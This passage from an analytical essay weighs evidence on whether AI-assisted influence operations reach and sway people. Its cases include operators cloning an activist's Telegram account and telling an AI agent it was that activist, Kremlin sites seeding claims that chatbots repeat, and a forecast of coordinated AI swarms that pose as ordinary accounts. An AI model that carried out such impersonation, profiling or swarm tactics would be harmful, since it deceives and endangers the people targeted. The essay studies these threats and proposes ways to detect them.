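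This is partly true by definition if reach is measured by the Breakout Scale, because press coverage puts an operation in Category Four even if few people read it.

"Bogus Bylines" offers better evidence, because the same operators used ChatGPT to write both articles and comments about the same war. Editors published the articles, but the comments went almost unnoticed. The comparison isn't perfect either, because the articles were longer and the operators had tailored them to each outlet. Still, the result is consistent with the "Fish Food" tweets, where account size explained most of the difference in views.

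The operations that failed also fit this pattern, including the Burke Institute and the French network of fake newsrooms. Shivam's *AI scaling fake newsrooms, surveillance, and online dating scams* describes how the French operators standardised their prompts so that Claude's articles could go into the publishing system automatically. Neither operation had many readers, because imitating a trusted institution doesn't bring in that institution's audience.

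Russia also used trusted channels before language models could help. In two of Brandt's examples, Russia used a false persona to place articles on independent news sites in 2016 and recruited unwitting freelance journalists in 2020. The journalists were very similar to the staff of the Social Research Center.

The text still matters. Someone at Middle East Monitor had to accept the articles, and ChatGPT had polished both the articles and the emails that offered them. An operation that can persuade a dozen editors may not need to be especially good at persuading the public. In such a case, the AI's writing and the outlet's audience are both causes of the reach, and it may not be possible to attribute it to just one of them.

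The Talarico video is the hardest case for the explanation. It had more than 850,000 views in its first day on X, and the chatbots did not repeat the claim until the following morning. Large accounts may have shared it, or fake accounts may have inflated the count, but the video might also have spread because it made a shocking accusation just before an election.

Vinci, a former CIA officer, disagrees more broadly with the emphasis on distribution and argues that the greatest danger is AI's ability to persuade people through sustained, personal engagement. The operations that reached an audience provide little evidence about this, since they mostly broadcast or published their messages. Online trials suggest that AI persuades best in conversation, so an operation that found a cheap way to start conversations could succeed without a newspaper or radio station.

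The explanation would be weaker if a series of operations showed small accounts using AI-written posts to reach large, genuine audiences without help from the press, celebrities or big accounts. The Talarico video could be an early example if investigators can rule out such help. The explanation would also be weaker if articles placed in real outlets usually drew few readers. Page views from the outlets that published the "Bogus Bylines" articles would be a good place to start checking this.

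An experiment could test how much the text contributes. Editors could agree to receive some fictitious pitches over the following year, without knowing which. Researchers would write the pitches in imperfect English and have AI edit a random half. If editors accepted 20 of every 100 edited pitches but only 2 of every 100 unedited ones, AI editing would account for most of the placements, even though the outlets supplied all the readers. If editors accepted both kinds at about the same rate, Nimmo's view would look much stronger.

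## What low engagement does and does not show

Most exposed influence operations found few readers, and most of those that did better borrowed an audience from someone else. This could be taken as good news about AI persuasion in general. Spelled out, the argument would run:

1. The operations that investigators have exposed are similar to the ones they haven't.
2. Engagement tracks influence, so an operation with few likes, replies and shares changed few minds.
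3. The operators were using AI to persuade people.
4. They used it about as well as anyone can.
5. So AI persuasion is not yet dangerous in practice.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If the operators mostly used AI for translation, for example, their failure is weak evidence about how well AI persuades.

### Are the exposed operations typical?

Journalists, rival campaigns and platform staff have many chances to notice an operation that reaches millions of people, so undiscovered operations are probably small. Those behind the exposed operations range from one person writing tweets in Kenya to the staff of Russian state media. Anthropic picked its nine cases for being notable and novel, so they may be more impressive than average.

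However, developers see only their own users. An operator who runs a downloadable model on a private computer leaves no record with OpenAI or Anthropic. Developers also step in early. Anthropic, for example, disrupted several operations before they could build an audience. Suppose ten firms start fake campaigns against the drinks tax that would each need three months to find readers, and a developer shuts down nine of them in the first month. Those nine will show almost no engagement, whether or not they would have worked. Statisticians call this censoring, because the observation ends before the outcome has had time to happen.

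Censoring can't explain every failure. The "Bogus Bylines" operators were active for about 15 months, yet their comments went almost unnoticed. Losing access to one company's model also doesn't necessarily stop an operation, as the campaign against Takaichi showed.

Developers have a stake in how their results look, which can affect their wording. Anthropic wrote that the Kenyan operation failed to "reach or influence any real people", but a lack of visible engagement doesn't prove that nobody read the tweets. Operators have the opposite interest, because they want their superiors or clients to keep paying. Thomas Rid, who studies influence operations at Johns Hopkins University, told the Lawfare podcast that a collective fear of such operations helps explain why several Russian contractors work in the field. Contractors in that market have good reason to exaggerate their impact, and the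 "Dark Clark" operators did take credit for other people's work. When an operator's report and a public count disagree, the public count is usually more reliable.

Fewer people may also be looking for influence operations. CNA reports that the US government cut back its election protection teams in 2025, and that Meta and other social media companies have shrunk their platform safety teams. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta set up their own election units, which means more of the public record comes from companies with a stake in it.

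The exposed cases are a fair guide to large public operations but a poor one to operations that are small, private or recently begun.

### Does engagement track influence?

A post can't persuade someone who never sees it, and reactions generally rise with views. This supports inferring low influence from low engagement, which is all the reassuring argument requires. The best-known evidence is about the reverse inference, from a large audience to a large effect.

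In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users at several points during the 2016 election campaign and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds. They estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one post from the agency. But 1% of the surveyed users accounted for 70% of the exposures. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about 4 of the agency's posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, who mostly favoured Trump already, received about nine times as many of the agency's posts as Democrats or independents.

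Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's opinions, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. Their best estimate was that exposure was associated with a 0.18-point fall in Trump's vote, with a 90% interval from a 1.15-point fall to a 0.78-point rise. Only about 21% of American adults used Twitter, so even a 0.78-point rise among users would be about 0.16 points across all adults.

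The result for opinions is less precise. For 17 of the 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarisation, the researchers could rule out links larger than 0.2 standard deviations. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, that is 6 points, more than the AI's lead over elite debaters. So the study makes a large effect on opinion unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. Because the study wasn't an experiment, the people who saw many of the posts may also have differed from the rest in ways that hid an effect.

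The study covered Twitter alone, and it did not examine the hacked Democratic emails or any effect on people's faith in elections.

A newer study looks for a different kind of influence. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University described it in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), an interview published as their paper came out in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They and their co-authors tracked 11 false stories about President Zelensky and his wife buying luxuries, following them through social media and into Google searches. The stories came from Storm-1516, the Russian group behind the Talarico video.

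The researchers calculated what share of X posts mentioning Zelensky also contained a story's keyword, before and after the story appeared. For one story the keyword was "Cartier", which almost nobody had mentioned together with Zelensky before, but which anyone discussing the story had to use. Because the keywords were this unusual, the earlier share was close to zero, and the researchers could attribute nearly all of the later posts containing the keyword to the story without a control group. On average, about 8% of the posts about Zelensky in the week after a story appeared concerned that story.

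An 8% share of X posts about Zelensky is a lot, but it includes posts by people who were debunking the Cartier story or laughing at it. The share also doesn't show whether other subjects lost attention. If X normally carries 100,000 posts a week about Zelensky, 8% could mean that 8,000 of them changed subject or that people wrote about 8,700 extra ones. Searches are ambiguous too, since someone who looks up Zelensky and Cartier may be checking whether the story is false. But searches, unlike likes, can reveal the interest of people who never react in public.

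The 11 stories may also be among the group's more successful ones, because the researchers chose well-documented cases. Meduza's *«Шторм-1516» — самое мощное оружие России в войне дезинформации* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, counts more than 190 fabricated stories since August 2023, over 40% of them aimed at Ukraine. The group used AI to process its audio and video, but large accounts also helped spread the stories, including one on X with more than 630,000 followers that shared about 60 of them. The 8% therefore measures the whole campaign and does not isolate what AI added.

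Linvill argues that Storm-1516 is trying to change what people talk about, not necessarily what they believe. This may affect politicians who take the conversation as a sign of what voters think. According to Meduza, JD Vance publicly repeated the story about Zelensky's yachts when he was a senator, while explaining why he opposed further aid to Ukraine. The story may have only given him a talking point without changing his mind, but that would still be useful to Russia.

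These two studies don't conflict, because Eady and colleagues looked for changes in opinions and votes, while the Clemson team measured what people discussed. Neither found an operation with low engagement and high influence, so neither refutes the premise. If an operation aims to change the conversation, engagement is almost the aim itself, so a post that nobody answers or shares has failed.

Low engagement is weaker evidence of low influence when an operation doesn't need the public to react. Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University told CNA that falsehoods in private messaging apps are much harder to track. An operator linked to the United Arab Emirates used Claude to profile 18 members of the European Parliament and to write testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic couldn't confirm that any of this material reached its intended audience. If it did,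 its effect would depend on how a few dozen officials responded, which likes on X wouldn't measure.

Engagement counts also miss influence that reaches people through chatbots, as the Portal Kombat network showed. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of the 128 answers counted. GDI sought out subjects that lacked good sources, so the rate for ordinary questions is probably much lower. The test also doesn't measure how many people ask about such subjects.

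### What the operators used AI for

Some operators clearly used AI to persuade, as with the French agency's slanted articles and the false stories from Bangladesh. Others used it mostly for office work. The Iranian institutions had Claude write manuals, planning documents and arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral. In the Central African Republic, it drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the president and to Russia, and scored staff articles to help decide whom to dismiss. In "Dark Clark", ChatGPT mainly wrote reports for a superior.

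Even when the output was propaganda, people had often decided on the message before they used the model. The Kenyan operator brought topics and drafts to Claude, which turned them into tweets that looked spontaneous. Anthropic concluded that the model mainly helped the operation by increasing volume and making the content seem authentic. If those tweets persuaded nobody, the operator's talking points may be the reason.

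Operators have so far shown more interest in using AI to produce more content than to produce better content, so they may not be using it as well as they could. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report for Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) write that AI has increased the speed and scale of influence operations, whereas researchers had expected it to make them better and more sophisticated. There is still some reason to think that operators use AI about as well as possible. Many are professionals with budgets who have had capable models for several years, and if there were an easy way to turn a chatbot into mass influence, somebody would probably have found it.

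The strength of the models is probably not the main limit. The operators in Anthropic's influence cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None used the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, though the first Fable model came out only in June 2026, late in the period the company's report covers. One of the persuaders in the debater study was an Opus model, so a model of roughly that kind could already beat champions in a long conversation.

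Most operators published posts and articles rather than holding long conversations, perhaps because so few strangers will talk to a chatbot about politics. If so, the operators faced a real constraint and didn't just overlook conversation as an option, though the Wisconsin campaign's AI conversations show that some people will take part.

### Conversations in an activist's name

One operation in Anthropic's report did use AI for conversation. Its agent imitated a real activist and talked politics with his contacts inside Iran. Anthropic linked the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, and found that at least four of the people involved worked for the official media of the group's political wing.

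The operators cloned the activist's Telegram account and told the agent in Persian that it was now the activist. They used about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They gathered material from more than 500 social media channels and sorted the people they found by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. On one occasion they sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

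Strangers rarely answer a chatbot, but the activist's contacts already knew him and had reasons to reply. The operators reached an audience that someone else had built, as "Bogus Bylines" did through news sites, but this audience was small and trusted the activist personally.

Nobody has published evidence that the conversations changed anyone's mind. The known audience is also tiny, so the case is not evidence of mass influence. But low public engagement does not show that the conversations failed, because a private chat produces no public likes or shares even when it succeeds. Persuasion may not be the main danger here, since a contact who trusts the account might reveal something that leads to an arrest.

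A developer that still holds the transcripts from a case like this one could have trained raters check whether the contacts moved towards the operators' position or agreed to do something. This would be weaker evidence than a trial with a control group, but much stronger than a follower count.

Low engagement therefore shows only that, up to late 2026, AI-written posts and articles rarely won much public attention for operations that had no audience of their own. That is useful to know about fake accounts, but it doesn't show whether AI persuades people in private conversations or through chatbots they consult by choice.

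### Swarms or a shortage of attention

The evidence so far also does not show what will happen when operators use AI better. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect a qualitative change. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to reactions as they come in, need little human supervision, and can work across platforms.

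Such a swarm might first map the communities on a network and join each one with suitable slang and interests. Its agents would then post similar views in many places and like one another's posts. People judge what is reasonable partly by what others seem to think, so an apparent majority could shift opinion even if no single post was persuasive. In the online trials, by contrast, a chatbot has to win an argument. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts, and that a move to smaller communities or verified news outlets could reduce them.

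Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections. They say AI-made falsehoods matter only if AI adds more falsehood than reliable information, and people notice the falsehoods and are persuaded by them. They think the main limit is attention. The internet already holds far more false material than anyone reads, the people who consume most of it go looking for it, and producing more doesn't create more demand. Simon and Altay also cite an experiment in which about 1.7 million persuadable American voters were exposed to an average of 754 political adverts over eight months, with minimal effect.

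They concede that AI content could matter more on subjects with little other coverage, and that conversations with language models change minds in experiments, though they doubt that people would engage in the same way without being paid. They also expect people to trust AI more as it becomes more accurate. Their argument therefore applies better to floods of fake posts than to persuasion by a trusted chatbot.

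The disagreement is largely about what limited operations like the Internet Research Agency's. Schroeder and colleagues accept that Eady and colleagues found no detectable effect on opinions, but they point to the cost and slow pace of human work and the few variations people can try, all limits that AI would remove. If the main limit was people's attention, as Simon and Altay's argument implies, AI would do little to remove it. The Twitter data give some support to both views. 1% of the Russian accounts supplied 89% of the Russian content in people's feeds, so adding more ordinary accounts would have achieved little, but a system that could identify and copy what the top accounts were doing might have achieved a lot.

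Learning from reactions requires an audience, though. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new wording raises the share of viewers who like a post from 1% to 1.5%, at the usual 5% significance level, a swarm needs about 7,700 views of each version. A single account whose posts get 57 views, like the smallest one in "Fish Food", would need about 135 posts per version. A thousand such accounts would get 57,000 views each time they all posted, enough to compare about seven versions. Coordination helps, but a swarm would already need a huge audience to run the millions of small tests that Schroeder and colleagues suggest. These tests would also measure what people like, which may not be what changes their minds.

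The two positions imply different observations:

| What to check | If the swarm forecast is right | If the sceptics are right | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks of new, unknown accounts | They win real followers in several communities | They go unnoticed unless a trusted source repeats them | Closer to the sceptics |
| Who sees false content | It reaches many people who weren't looking for it | A small group that seeks it out sees most of it | Exposure was concentrated in 2016; unclear for AI-written posts |
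| What people think others believe | Their estimates drift towards the swarm's position | Their estimates change little | Unknown |
| Chatbot answers | Planted claims turn up even on well-covered subjects | Planted claims turn up mainly where coverage is thin | GDI looked only where coverage was thin |

The swarm forecast is harder to refute, because a good swarm would look like a crowd of ordinary people. A failure to find swarms could mean that none exist or that they are evading detection. Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms scan continuously for groups of accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence, and that outsiders audit the results. Repeated surveys of what people think their neighbours believe would also help, since a swarm that makes a view falsely appear to have majority support should affect the answers even if nobody can identify its accounts.

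The sceptics also have a problem, because a quiet election proves less than it seems to. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that analysts did not think AI adverts had been pivotal in the 2026 midterms. Simon and Altay would have expected this, but it is the analysts' judgement, not a measured effect. The adverts were also paid for, so they didn't test the swarm forecast. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, told KPBS that by 2028 viewers won't be able to tell AI adverts from ordinary ones. If he is right and the effects stay small, the sceptics will have much stronger evidence.

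Some possible harms wouldn't appear in engagement counts or election results. Ahmed told CNA that the existence of fakes lets people dismiss real evidence as invented, and that he worries more about a slow loss of trust in institutions than about changed votes. Schroeder and colleagues add that some operators may welcome exposure by investigators, because the news spreads doubt about what is genuine. Simon and Altay also worry about trust, but they partly blame alarm about AI, which could make people less satisfied with democracy even if the operations themselves reach no one.
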